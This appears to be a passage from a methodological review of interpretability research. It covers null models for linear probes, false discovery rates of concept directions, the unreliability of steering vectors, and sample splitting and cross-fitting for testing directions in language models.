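| Null model | What it removes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Any link between labels and activations | Could the method get this score by fitting noise? |
| Random weights | Everything the network learned | Does the score depend on training? |
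| Some blocks re-initialised | What those blocks learned | Do those blocks add to what the rest supplies? |
| Rotated activations | Any special role of single units | Do units match concepts better than arbitrary directions do? |
| Early checkpoint | What the network learned later | Did the structure appear after this point? |

Shuffling labels takes little compute and shows whether a probe can fit arbitrary labels. In *To See or To Please* (2026), probes that detected whether a vision-language model had received the real image were at least 99% accurate at their best layer. With random labels on 1,000 activations, the same kind of probe did not exceed 53% accuracy at any layer of three models.

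But shuffled labels can be far too easy to beat. *PhysSAE* (Patil, Eshwar R and Honnavar, 2026) searched small networks trained to solve physics equations for quantities such as the slope of the solution at each point in space and time. Shuffling a quantity's values among the points makes it jagged. Any network of this kind can approximate many smooth functions, so every smooth quantity passed easily, whether or not training had anything to do with it.

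Patil and colleagues instead compared each network with null networks, which were five untrained networks and networks trained on other equations. In a network trained on Burgers' equation, which describes a simple fluid flow, a probe recovered the equation's diffusion term with an R² of 0.66. The 95th percentile for the null networks was below 0.08. This comparison is stronger than one with random weights alone because it also controls for effects that training on any equation would have.

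A network with random weights sometimes gives almost the same result as a trained one. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) reports that probes for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on a network trained to generate drug molecules and 0.581 on an untrained copy. For molecular size and weight, probes on the untrained copy scored slightly higher. In *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), a search for features in three language models scored 0.76–0.84 on the trained versions and 0.60–0.68 on random ones. The paper attributes the random networks' scores above 0.5 to similarities between the input vectors.

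When a trained network does beat a random one, the gap doesn't show what training changed, because the two differ in many ways at once. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) copied one trained property at a time onto random weights in image networks and measured how well a linear decoder could reconstruct a layer's input from its output. A layer's weights stretch the input along certain directions by certain amounts. Copying the trained directions improved reconstruction in 11 of 13 networks, while copying the trained amounts tended to worsen it. A trained network could therefore beat a random one, or lose to it, because of general properties of its weights that have little to do with any concept.

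Random rotation is a useful control for claims about single units. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) counted how many visual concepts, such as lamps, had a matching unit in one layer of a network trained to recognise places. After they randomly rotated the layer's 256 units, the count fell by 80%. The rotation lost no information, since the next layer could undo it, so the network's own units must have matched the concepts unusually well.

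The same null is useless for an ordinary linear probe. If Q is the rotation, then (Qw) · (Qh) = w · h, so the rotated probe gives every sentence the same score as before. All B null results would equal the real one, so p would be (1 + B)/(B + 1) = 1.

Early checkpoints can show whether a method's result appears before the network learns the task. Sutter and colleagues' eight-layer alignment maps already fitted Pythia before it began to learn the task, which is a reason to distrust them. But a concept can form before the behaviour it supports, like the direction that Ward and colleagues found in a model that didn't yet backtrack, and a checkpoint that already has the concept is a bad null model for it. Checkpoints from one training run also resemble each other, so the formula for p doesn't apply to them, because it assumes that the real network could have been any one of the draws.

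### What a random network contains

Random weights don't empty a network of information. They can even make a property easier to read than it was in the input. Take two inputs x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and the property "exactly one of them is 1". No weighted sum of the inputs gives this property. Now add a single unit with arbitrary weights:

u = max(0, 0.7x₁ + 0.4x₂ − 0.5)

| x₁ | x₂ | u | 2x₁ + x₂ − 5u |
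|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |

The last column matches the property exactly, so a linear probe on x₁, x₂ and u would predict it perfectly. Nobody trained the unit, and most other weights that bend the function somewhere between the four inputs would also have worked, though the probe would have needed different weights.

Kutluozen and colleagues make the general point that, with enough random features, a linear probe can recover almost any sufficiently smooth function of the input. In their simulation, about 100 random units were enough to recover two hidden quantities almost perfectly. They suggest also measuring the reverse, how much of the variation in the activations the hidden quantities explain. For the scenes of people and animals, this was 0.18 in the trained DINOv3 and 0.02 in the random one, a much larger relative gap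 than in the probe results. On two other sets of images, though, the trained network had better probe results but a lower reverse score than the random one, so the reverse score doesn't settle the question either.

For this reason, a p-value from a comparison with random weights needs careful interpretation. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares language models with recordings of brain activity, calls its random-weight models "a matched reference, not a permutation null". Comparing trained models with them shows what training adds beyond the architecture, tokenization and fitted readout. We already know that a trained network's weights aren't random, so the size of the gap between trained and random-weight models is usually more informative than whether p falls below 0.05. Heap and colleagues found features that scored well in random transformers, which is a reason to report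 that gap for sparse autoencoders too.

### Real structure with the wrong name

A probe may perform better on a trained network than on a random one even if the trained network doesn't use the property being probed, because training can make that property easier to read as a side effect of learning something else.

These null models also don't test whether the researcher has named the variable correctly. In the earlier case, the network has learned to recognise obedience but not honesty, yet the honesty probe still gets 80%. The probe gets about 50% with shuffled labels, and it also does worse on random networks, on networks whose relevant blocks the researcher has re-initialised, and on checkpoints from before the network learned obedience. If a single unit holds the variable, that unit will match the honesty label better than most rotated units do. All these comparisons correctly indicate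 that the network has learned something, but they don't indicate that what it learned is obedience.

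## How often do these artifacts appear?

A comparison with null models tests one finding at a time. To decide how far to trust such findings in general, it would help to know how often they are wrong, which could mean any of three rates:

- The false positive rate is the share of concepts missing from the network that a method reports anyway.
- The false discovery rate is the share of reported concepts that are wrong, either because the network lacks the concept or because the direction stands for something else.
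- The input failure rate is the share of inputs on which a correct direction doesn't work, for example because adding it pushes the answer the wrong way.

Suppose researchers test 1,000 candidate concepts, and the network has variables for 300 of them. Their test flags 95% of the real concepts and 40% of the absent ones, so they report 285 real concepts and 280 absent ones:

false discovery rate = 280 / (285 + 280) ≈ 50%

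Suppose researchers test 1,000 concepts, about 300 of which are real, using a method that detects 95% of real concepts and has a 40% false positive rate. About half of the concepts they report would be wrong. If only 100 of the 1,000 were real, the same test would give 95 true findings and 360 false ones, so 79% of the reported concepts would be wrong. Estimating how many published concepts are wrong therefore requires knowing how many of the concepts researchers tried were real, even when the false positive rate is well measured.

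Suppose each of the 285 correct directions steers the wrong way on 20% of inputs. The other 280 are unrelated to their concepts, so they steer the wrong way about half the time. Averaged over all 565 directions, steering goes the wrong way on about 35% of inputs. The average would be the same if all 565 were correct and each steered the wrong way on 35% of inputs.

### Inputs on which steering backfires

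The best counts of these artifacts are for individual inputs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues built difference-of-means vectors for 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a model's personality or attitudes. For each question, they added the vector at seven strengths and measured how the score of the desired answer changed relative to the other answer. In several datasets, the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs.

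They randomised which answer was labelled A or B, and Yes or No, so that the vectors wouldn't just represent a letter or word. Even with this balanced training data, steering worked much better in some datasets when the desired answer had a particular label. In one dataset about accepting correction, for example, it worked better when the desired answer was B.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, ran a similar test on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 36 datasets and 500 test questions from each. Steering lowered the relative score of the desired answer for about a third of the questions. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. (A lower score doesn't always change which answer the model gives, so fewer than a third of the answers need have got worse.)

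A third is close to the 35% in the example and is ambiguous in the same way. In a dataset where 3% of inputs backfire, the direction is clearly related to the behaviour. At 50%, it does no better than an unrelated vector would, so it seems wrong to call it a correct direction that fails on half its inputs. Braun and colleagues found that steering was more reliable when the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions. They suggest that steering becomes unreliable when no coherent direction represents the behaviour. If so, the reported direction in those datasets is a false discovery. The inverted vectors that Torop and colleagues found are another kind of failure, because they consistently push the wrong way.

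When steering fails, its effect sometimes looks no different from that of a random vector. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), probes on Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazardous cases from benign ones with an AUC of up to 0.982. A steering vector meant to correct the model's mistakes fixed 5 of the 79 hazards the model had missed, but made it miss 5 of the 65 it had caught. A random direction fixed 7 and made the model miss 7. At ten times the strength, the steering vector fixed 19 and made the model miss 4, but the comparison with a random direction used the lower strength.

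Failure counts also depend heavily on the settings. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) steered three small models towards 150 concepts and found that success rose and then fell as the vector got stronger, and that the useful range of strengths varied by concept and prompt. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) reports that hundreds of concepts appeared impossible to steer until the researchers slightly changed the tokens and layers from which they took the vectors. A survey that used only the original settings would have counted all of these concepts as failures.

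Other surveys report average scores, which can't be converted into any of the three rates. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) tested 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B and used GPT-4.1 to grade how strongly each reply showed the intended behaviour, from 0 to 100. For personality traits, steering averaged 90.8 and a prompt asking for the trait averaged 87.9. For public figures such as Marie Curie, steering averaged 51.4 and prompting 89.1. Imitating Marie Curie may take more than one added vector, so the low score is weak evidence that the model has no representation of her. Steering also made replies less relevant, with an average relevance of 44.0 compared with about 80 for prompting.

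### Good detectors that steer badly

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. Each label-informed method got 144 training examples per concept. For detection, the methods had to identify new texts that expressed the concept. For steering, a language model graded replies from 0 to 2 separately on whether they expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is 0 if any grade is 0.

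| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, trained for detection and steering together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with the labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |
| Steering vector optimised on the output | 0.912 | 0.026 |
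| Autoencoder feature with the concept's name | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The linear probe was among the best detectors but among the worst methods for steering. The word-count classifier, which never uses Gemma's activations, came within 0.03 of the linear probe, so most of the probe's success could come from the vocabulary of the texts. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure of mathematics* (2026) similarly reports that word statistics already captured what concept vectors reflected of the links between mathematical definitions.

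The training data for AxBench also contain a nuisance variable, which is the model that wrote each text. GPT-4o mini wrote the texts that express each concept, while the Gemma model under test wrote the texts that don't. A direction for GPT-4o mini's style would therefore separate the training examples perfectly. The test data partly control for this, because they include texts in which GPT-4o mini used a related word in a different sense.

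A larger, more recent survey, *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026), had much better results for label-informed methods. It used difference-of-means vectors built for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honesty and deception. For each pair, language models wrote 1,000 stories on each side, with two stories from every shared setup, which should remove many nuisance variables. At the best settings, steering scored 1.18 to 1.27 on the same kind of scale as AxBench, around five times AxBench's result for difference of means.

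The two scores aren't directly comparable, though, because AxBench used general instructions that often had nothing to do with the concept. Scherbakov and colleagues wrote prompts on the theme of each pair, so even an unsteered reply might get some credit for expressing one side. The strongest steering also damaged the text. At each model's best layer, between 2% and 47% of replies became highly repetitive when the researchers steered towards the second concept in each pair.

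In another experiment, Scherbakov and colleagues steered against features that shifted during jailbreaks (attacks that get a model to comply with harmful requests) and tested random directions for comparison. Qwen3-8B's average harmfulness score was 0.527 without steering, 0.079 with feature steering and 0.377 with random directions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the corresponding scores were 0.340, 0.201 and 0.332. Random directions reduced the score by about a third as much as steering against the features did in Qwen, but only 6% as much in Llama.

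To test detection, Scherbakov and colleagues searched 128,000 real conversations or web texts for each concept, kept the 128 highest-scoring texts, and used a language model to check whether any of the marked passages expressed the concept. Between 49.1% and 54.1% of the texts passed. That would be impressive for a rare concept, since the search kept only one text in a thousand. For a common property such as formality, almost any direction might do as well, and running the same search along random directions would show how much these vectors add. The percentages are of texts, not concepts, so they don't mean that about half of the 1,036 vectors are wrong.

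### Directions with the wrong name

Finding the false discovery rate requires checking what each reported direction represents, and few studies check more than a handful of concepts. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* used distributed alignment search to find an "arithmetic truth" subspace in three language models. Changing this subspace could turn wrong answers into right ones. But on new examples, a probe on the subspace predicted the model's own answer perfectly and the true answer no better than chance. The subspace therefore represented what the model was about to say, much as Yu and colleagues' supposed correctness direction followed the model's preferences.

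A random vector is too weak a control to expose such a mistake. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) proposes using the vector for a rival concept as the control. Suppose steering towards one ethical framework raises that framework's score by g + s, where g comes from talking about ethics at all and s is specific to the framework. The rival framework's vector also raises the score by g, so subtracting its effect leaves s. A random vector adds neither g nor s, so subtracting its effect leaves g + s and makes a general ethics vector look specific. In this study, the vectors for the rival frameworks were interchangeable.

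How much this matters depends on the model. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) steered two models with vectors for particular tasks and with other directions of equal length. In Llama, the target task's vector had an effect of 0.824, and none of the four comparison directions exceeded 0.085. In Qwen, the target task's vector scored 0.544, well above the 0.175 for a random direction, but three other meaningful directions scored between 0.612 and 0.665. Comparing the Qwen vector only with a random direction would have made it look specific to the task.

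### Behavior Is Not Representation

The largest check of the directions themselves compares them with the features of a sparse autoencoder. Shukla's 2026 conference paper *Behavior Is Not Representation* applied four steering methods at five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT, using 950 concepts from AxBench and a set of computer-security concepts. It then broke each vector down into autoencoder features. If a concept's vector represents that concept, the feature with the same name should be among the 20 that best match the vector. This happened for at most 0.4% of concepts, and none of the 20 combinations of method and layer did significantly better than chance after correction for multiple comparisons.

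If the autoencoder had 16,000 features, like those used in AxBench, 20 features chosen at random would include the right one for about 1.2 of the 950 concepts, compared with about 4 concepts at 0.4%. Vectors trained by gradient descent had the largest effects on behaviour but were almost perpendicular to the features for their concepts.

Reading this as a false discovery rate of over 99% requires assuming that the autoencoder has found the network's real features and that those features have the right names, and there are good reasons to doubt both assumptions.

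The names are easier to test, and AxBench did so indirectly. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the feature, instead of taking the one with the concept's name, detection improved from an AUC of 0.695 to 0.917, so another feature must often have tracked the concept better. Wu and colleagues blame part of the autoencoders' poor performance on the automatic names, which tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts. They also used autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2B before instruction tuning, because none were available for the instruction-tuned version.

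*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) created artificial activations from 3,200 known feature vectors in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Three types of autoencoder explained 67–73% of the variation in the activations but recovered almost none of the true features. A fourth type recovered nearly all of them in one setting. An autoencoder that reconstructs activations fairly well can therefore still be a poor reference.

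Even with perfect features, a steering vector could work without matching the feature for its concept. Under Venkatesh and Kurapath's algebra, very different vectors can have the same effect, and a broad concept might be spread over more than 20 narrow features.

The objection is weaker against another of Shukla's results. The vectors calculated directly from activations did align with some features, mainly ones for formatting and syntax. Automatic names should be more reliable for such simple features. If Shukla used AxBench's training examples, the pattern could arise because the positive and negative texts had different authors. So the study is good evidence that these vectors contain a lot besides their named concepts, but weak evidence that the concepts are absent from Gemma.

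A useful check would be to build a difference-of-means vector from texts where a feature is active and texts where it isn't. If that vector recovers the feature but the one built from the concept's labels doesn't, the feature is probably misnamed. If neither recovers it, the recovery test may be too strict.

### When the truth is known

Artificial data need no reference, because the researchers decide which concepts exist. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) trained linear probes on 2 million activations to detect 4,096 planted features. The probes' average F1 score was 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best autoencoder. These scores correspond to roughly one error for every 19 correct detections by the probes and one for every four by the autoencoder.

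The probes did well at finding planted features, but every feature they looked for was there, so the result gives no false positive rate. Measuring one would also require labels for concepts that nobody had planted. Random labels would be too easy to reject. For a harder test, researchers could use a label that agrees with a planted feature 80% of the time, as honesty agreed with obedience in the earlier example, and count how often a method reports it as a separate concept.

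The closest thing to a measured false positive rate comes from *Many Are My Names* (2026), which named the effects of autoencoder features. It steered a language model with each feature on 12 prompts, had another language model judge the changes, and then sorted the effects into classes by hand. It put random directions through the same process. At three successive depths, 31%, 23% and 15% of the random directions got a description more definite than "indistinct", such as an "atmospheric" or "melancholic" tone, compared with 74%, 74% and 79% of the real features. The random-network experiments in the previous section measure something similar, but each covers only a few concepts.

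### Is there a field-wide rate?

There is no field-wide estimate of any of the three rates. The table gives the closest available figures, but none of them should be applied to label-informed methods in general.

| Method and study | Model | Denominator | Result | Which rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the effects of random directions (*Many Are My Names*) | A language model at three depths | Random directions | 31%, 23% and 15% got a definite description | False positive |
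| Four steering methods (Shukla) | Gemma-2-2B-IT | 950 concepts | At least 99.6% lacked a matching feature in the top 20 | False discovery, but only if the features and names are right |
| Difference of means (Tan and colleagues) | Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat | Inputs in each of 40 datasets | Almost 50% backfired in several datasets | Input failure mixed with false discovery |
| Difference of means (Braun and colleagues) | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 500 inputs in each of 36 datasets | About a third backfired; 3–50% by dataset | Input failure mixed with false discovery |
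| Steering to correct errors (*Interpretability without actionability*) | Qwen 2.5 7B | 79 missed hazards | 94% stayed uncorrected at the lower strength | Input failure |
| Difference of means (Scherbakov and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B | About 265,000 high-scoring texts per test | 46–51% had no confirmed passage | Input failure, for detection |

Averaging these figures would be meaningless because they are proportions of different things, namely directions, concepts, questions and texts. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) also describes existing evaluations of steering as fragmented, since each covers only some methods and some of the relevant properties. The concepts aren't a random sample of those that researchers study. AxBench's list comes from the names of autoencoder features, while Scherbakov and colleagues chose concepts relevant to AI safety. Papers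 may also leave out concepts for which the method failed, so nobody knows how many concepts researchers tried.

Researchers can instead try to limit the false discovery rate within a single study. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, did this for 512 autoencoder features in Pythia-70M, using labels for positive and negative film reviews. The method creates a "knockoff" of each feature, a random copy with the same correlations to the other features but no further connection to the label. A classifier then receives both sets, and each feature gets the score

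W = |weight on the feature| − |weight on its knockoff|

If a feature adds no information about the label, its W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features with W below −t therefore estimates how many such features have W above t. Enkhbayar chose the smallest t at which the number below −t, plus one, was at most 10% of the number above t. This selected 129 features, so at most 11 features had W below −t.

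The 10% limit applies to the expected rate of false discoveries over many repetitions, so it doesn't guarantee that at most 13 of these particular 129 are false. It also relies on a Gaussian approximation of the features' distribution, which is questionable for features that are usually zero. Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations, but a feature can also miss the threshold because its effect is small or because other features carry the same information.

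More importantly, a false discovery here is a feature that adds no information about the label. A feature for the word "superb" would count as a true discovery, and so would a feature for obedience if the labels were for honesty. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a similar guarantee for patterns in a model's behaviour, but not for directions inside the model.

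## What does sample splitting fix?

Some false discoveries happen because researchers use the same examples to find a direction and to test it. Sample splitting prevents these by finding the direction on one part of the data and testing it on another. The size of the error it prevents is easiest to calculate when the data contains no real direction to find.

### Nine standard deviations from pure noise

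Suppose a researcher has 100 positive and 100 negative examples whose activations are pure noise. Each of the 4,096 numbers is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, whatever the label. The average of 100 draws has variance 1/100, so each coordinate of the difference of means d has variance 2/100. Adding up the squares of all the coordinates gives

expected ‖d‖² = 4,096 × 2/100 ≈ 82

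so d has length about 9. The researcher scores each example by h · d/‖d‖. The gap between the two classes' average scores is d · d/‖d‖ = ‖d‖, or about 9, while the scores within each class have a standard deviation of about 1. The classes therefore look nine standard deviations apart, and the AUC is almost exactly 1. The activations of new examples are independent of d, so new scores average 0 in both classes and the AUC is 0.5.

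In any single coordinate, the accidental difference between the classes is only about 0.14. The direction d lines up 4,096 of these accidents so that they all count in the same direction. With n examples per class, the gap is √(2 × 4,096/n), so it would take 8,192 examples per class to bring it down to one standard deviation. (Real activations vary more in some directions than others, which makes the problem less severe. If all the variation were spread evenly over 200 directions, 100 examples per class would give a gap of 2.)

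Now suppose the classes really differ, by two standard deviations along one direction. A probe along that direction would have an AUC of 0.92. The fitted d has length √(82 + 4) ≈ 9.3, so on the fitting data the result looks almost the same as it did with pure noise. On new data, the gap along d is about 0.43 and the AUC is 0.62. Only the new data distinguish this case from pure noise. However, the AUC on new data measures how well d separates the classes, not how well the best direction would, so a low score can mean that the researcher had too few examples to find a direction that exists.

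### Choosing the best head

New data can also be used twice. Suppose the researcher fits a direction for each of 1,000 attention heads, tests them all on the same 100 new positive and 100 new negative examples, and reports the best. (Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads.) If a head is useless, its AUC averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of

√[(100 + 100 + 1) / (12 × 100 × 100)] ≈ 0.041

The largest of 1,000 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The best useless head should therefore have an AUC of about 0.5 + 3.24 × 0.041 ≈ 0.63. A head with that score would have a p-value of about 0.0006 if it were the only one tested.

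Choosing the head requires its own split, so one part of the data is used to fit the directions, a second to choose the head and a third to test it. If the chosen head is useless, its expected AUC returns to 0.5 on the third part. This corrects the AUC estimate but doesn't improve the choice, because a head with a true AUC of 0.60 would usually score lower on the second part than the useless head that scores highest by chance.

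Choosing among layers has the same problem on a smaller scale. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, probed networks trained on recordings of the brain's electrical activity. In 36 comparisons, choosing the layer by its test score gave results 0.034 higher on average than choosing it on separate validation data, and 0.191 higher in the worst case. In nine of the 36, it also changed whether the chosen layer beat the output layer. A layer chosen by its test score can never score below the output layer, because the output layer is one of the candidates. Some of the 0.034 may not be luck, though, because in some datasets the validation and test recordings came from different people, for whom different layers could really be best.

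The error can also be small. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), which probed 12 layers per model, it averaged 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task.

Correcting for the number of candidates is an alternative to a third split. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) did this for a search over as many as 49 layers. Its weakest main result, an AUC of 0.686 on 423 examples, had a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹³, far below the corrected threshold of 0.001. The best of the 1,000 useless heads would fail such a test, since its p-value of 0.0006 becomes 0.6 when multiplied by 1,000. But the correction only shows that a score is above chance. It doesn't remove the upward bias from picking the best candidate, and the paper treats its best-layer results on new domains as upper bounds.

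### Cross-fitting a direction

Dividing 200 examples into three parts leaves few for each job. In cross-fitting, the parts swap roles so that every example is used for both fitting and testing. Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2026), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, describe it as one of the two ingredients of debiased machine learning, the other being orthogonalization. A version for a concept direction could work as follows:

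1. Divide the examples into five equal parts, called folds, with both labels in each. Keep related examples in the same fold.
2. Set fold k aside. Use only the other four to choose the layer (with a further split inside them), to calculate any averages needed for scaling, and to fit a direction vₖ of length 1.
3. Choose the sign of vₖ so that the positive examples in those four folds have the higher average score.
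4. Score the examples in fold k along vₖ and calculate their AUC.
5. Repeat for every fold and average the five AUCs.
6. Add the five directions and divide the sum by its length.

For steering, step 4 would instead add vₖ to the activations for the prompts in fold k and measure the change in output.

Some methods, such as principal component analysis, find a line without determining which end is positive, so the directions vₖ can have opposite signs and cancel in step 6. Flipping vₖ whenever its AUC on fold k is below 0.5 would fit the sign to the test data. With 20 positive and 20 negative examples in the fold, this would raise the expected AUC of a useless direction from 0.5 to about 0.57.

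Step 6 also requires all five directions to come from the same layer, but different folds may select different layers. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) repeated its choice of layer on 50 different splits and selected layer 30 16 times, layer 29 13 times and layer 33 8 times. To avoid a mismatch, the researcher could fix the layer beforehand using separate examples. This variation is also a reason not to report a single layer as the concept's location.

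The combined direction uses all 200 examples, so none are left to test it. For a difference of means, adding the directions before scaling to length 1 gives the same direction as fitting once to all 200 examples. The average AUC from step 5 therefore measures the fitting procedure's performance when it is applied to four-fifths of the data. Testing the combined direction itself requires examples from outside the five folds.

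Agreement between the folds is weaker evidence than it seems, because any two fitted directions share three of the four folds they were fitted on. Even with pure noise, their cosine similarity would be about 60/80 = 0.75. Gao and colleagues' refitted probes each left out a random fifth of the examples and had typical similarities of 0.81 to 0.90. Differences of means fitted that way to pure noise would have a similarity of about 0.8. Their probes did predict labels on new examples, so they weren't fitting only noise, but the similarities alone could not have shown this. It is fairer to compare directions fitted to two halves with no examples in common, since their similarity would be close to 0 for pure noise.

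Ahrens and colleagues simulated estimation with and without cross-fitting. They generated data in which one variable had no effect on another, but hidden factors influenced both. To get around the hidden factors, the method predicts the supposed cause from 200 outside variables, only six of which are relevant, and then uses the prediction in its place. When they used the same data to fit the prediction, with boosted decision trees, and to estimate the effect, the average estimate was 0.37, and none of the 95% confidence intervals from 1,000 simulated datasets contained the true value of 0. The trees had fitted some of the noise, which included the influence of the hidden factors. With cross-fitting, the average estimate was −0.02 and 95.9% of the intervals contained 0, but the estimates varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.108 instead of 0.037.

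### Keeping related examples together

A split only works if the two parts are independent, and randomly dividing a spreadsheet by row often doesn't make them independent. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects two striking results from its earlier version. The data were pairs of replies to the same request, each pair labeled with the reply a person preferred.

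One probe took as input the difference between the two replies' activations. Each pair supplied two rows, the difference Δ with one label and −Δ with the other. If the probe's weights w make w · Δ positive, they make w · (−Δ) negative, so a probe that has memorised one row also gets the other right. The probe's accuracy was 84.5% when the data was split by row and 61.5% in the corrected version, which splits by pair.

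The other probe scored one reply at a time and was right only 21.75% of the time, far worse than guessing. For 74% of the test replies, the other reply in the pair was in the training data. The two replies share a conversation but have opposite labels, so a probe that recognises the conversation gives the wrong answer. When the data was split so that both replies in a pair stayed together, accuracy was 54.9%. Kirin originally published the low score as evidence that the model stores preference as a comparison between replies, but has now withdrawn that evidence.

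*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) reports the same effect in another dataset of pairs. A probe's accuracy at one layer was 24.4% with a split by row and 56% with a split by pair. The best layer reached about 88%, so a researcher choosing layers with the row split could easily have picked the wrong one. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this by keeping pairs together when choosing a layer, and it uses only training data for that choice.

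The same thing can happen when examples share a template, topic or source, though pairs are the simplest case. In *Beyond Row-Level Prediction* (2026), the examples are pieces of data tables, and a probe could predict a piece's label by recognising which table it came from. The honesty researcher should therefore keep all replies about one city in the same fold, and do the same with rewordings of one question. Ahrens and colleagues give the equivalent rule for repeated observations of one person.

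Keeping related examples in the same fold sometimes makes almost no difference, but that is hard to know without trying it. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) tested probes that detect errors inserted into a model's reasoning, and keeping all variants of a problem in one fold changed the AUC by at most 0.003 in five models.

A dataset whose labels are balanced within each topic still needs a grouped split. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) describes a dataset of homepages in which balancing removed the influence of topic, but material from the same snapshot still appeared in both the training and test data. The AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.75 in an earlier estimate that controlled for such problems.

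The hardest version of the test holds out a whole dataset. *Latent Undertow* (2026) did this with probes meant to detect the intent behind a text. In ordinary five-fold tests, the probes' accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.01 across folds. When each fold was a different dataset, the standard deviation rose to between 0.25 and 0.30. The paper concludes that the probes had learned a mixture of intent and surface features of the datasets.

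### Finding a measure and then testing it

Social scientists have a similar problem when they look for categories in a set of texts and then use the same texts to test whether an experiment affected those categories. *How to make causal inferences using texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2022) calls the rule that turns a text into a category a codebook. It identifies two dangers in using the same documents to discover the codebook and estimate the effect.

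One problem that sample splitting fixes is overfitting, as in the pure-noise example. Texts can be categorised in so many ways that researchers can find a difference between two groups by chance and then easily think of a good explanation for it.

The other danger is that the codebook depends on who happened to receive the treatment. In their example, two people would write about candidates' morals if treated and about taxes if not. Two others would write about polarization if treated and immigration if not. If the experiment treats the first two, the researcher sees only morals and immigration. If it treats the last two, the researcher sees only taxes and polarization. Repeating the experiment would therefore measure different things, so there is no single effect to estimate. Cross-fitting a concept direction has a similar problem. If the folds produce very different directions, the average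 AUC may mix results for several variables.

Egami and colleagues recommend using half the documents to find the codebook, name its categories and check the names by reading examples. The researcher then makes no further changes and uses the other half once. If the researcher revises the codebook after seeing the second half, both dangers return.

In a survey experiment with 1,299 people, they asked how the government should treat someone who had entered the country illegally, and varied whether the person had a criminal history. They named the categories using the first half of the answers, then found that some of the names didn't fit the second half. Renaming the categories after seeing the second half would have defeated the purpose of the split, so they ran the experiment again with 1,094 new participants. This time, two researchers named the categories independently and agreed on the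 names before looking at the second half.

In interpretability, researchers often name a direction after reading the texts that score highest along it. If they test the name on those same texts, it will seem to fit because it was chosen to describe them. Choosing the name from one set of texts and checking it on another would be a fairer test. In *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text*, Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal (2025) use a language model to propose differences between two groups of texts, and they similarly split the sample so that they can test the proposals statistically. They also have people label texts to check that the described difference is really there.

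### Two uses in interpretability

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) argue in *I Predict Therefore I Am* that two ways of finding a concept should agree. They used 27 concepts, such as male and female or singular and plural, each with a set of word pairs. For each concept, they calculated a direction from the differences between the paired words' activations and trained a linear probe. They then scaled both to length 1 and compared every direction with every probe. Their theory predicts a similarity close to 1 when a direction and probe belong to the same concept, and a lower similarity otherwise.

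Liu and colleagues first used the same word pairs to train the probe and to calculate the difference of means. The two would then agree even on pure noise, because both would reflect the same chance patterns in those pairs. In a later check, they calculated the difference of means from one half of the word pairs and trained the probe on the other half. They also trained probes on shuffled labels for comparison. They report that the probe and the difference of means still agreed across several random splits in Pythia and Llama 2 models.

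This rules out agreement caused by reusing the same pairs, but not agreement caused by a nuisance variable that all the pairs share. One of the 27 concepts is the change from an adjective to an adverb, as in "usual" and "usually". In both halves, the second word of each such pair is also longer and ends in "-ly".

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* combines cross-fitting with control tasks, so it can measure some of what splitting does not fix. Each question supplies around 200 strongly correlated activations from the model's step-by-step reasoning, so the study keeps them all in the same fold. It chooses the penalty on the probe's weights by splitting the four training folds again.

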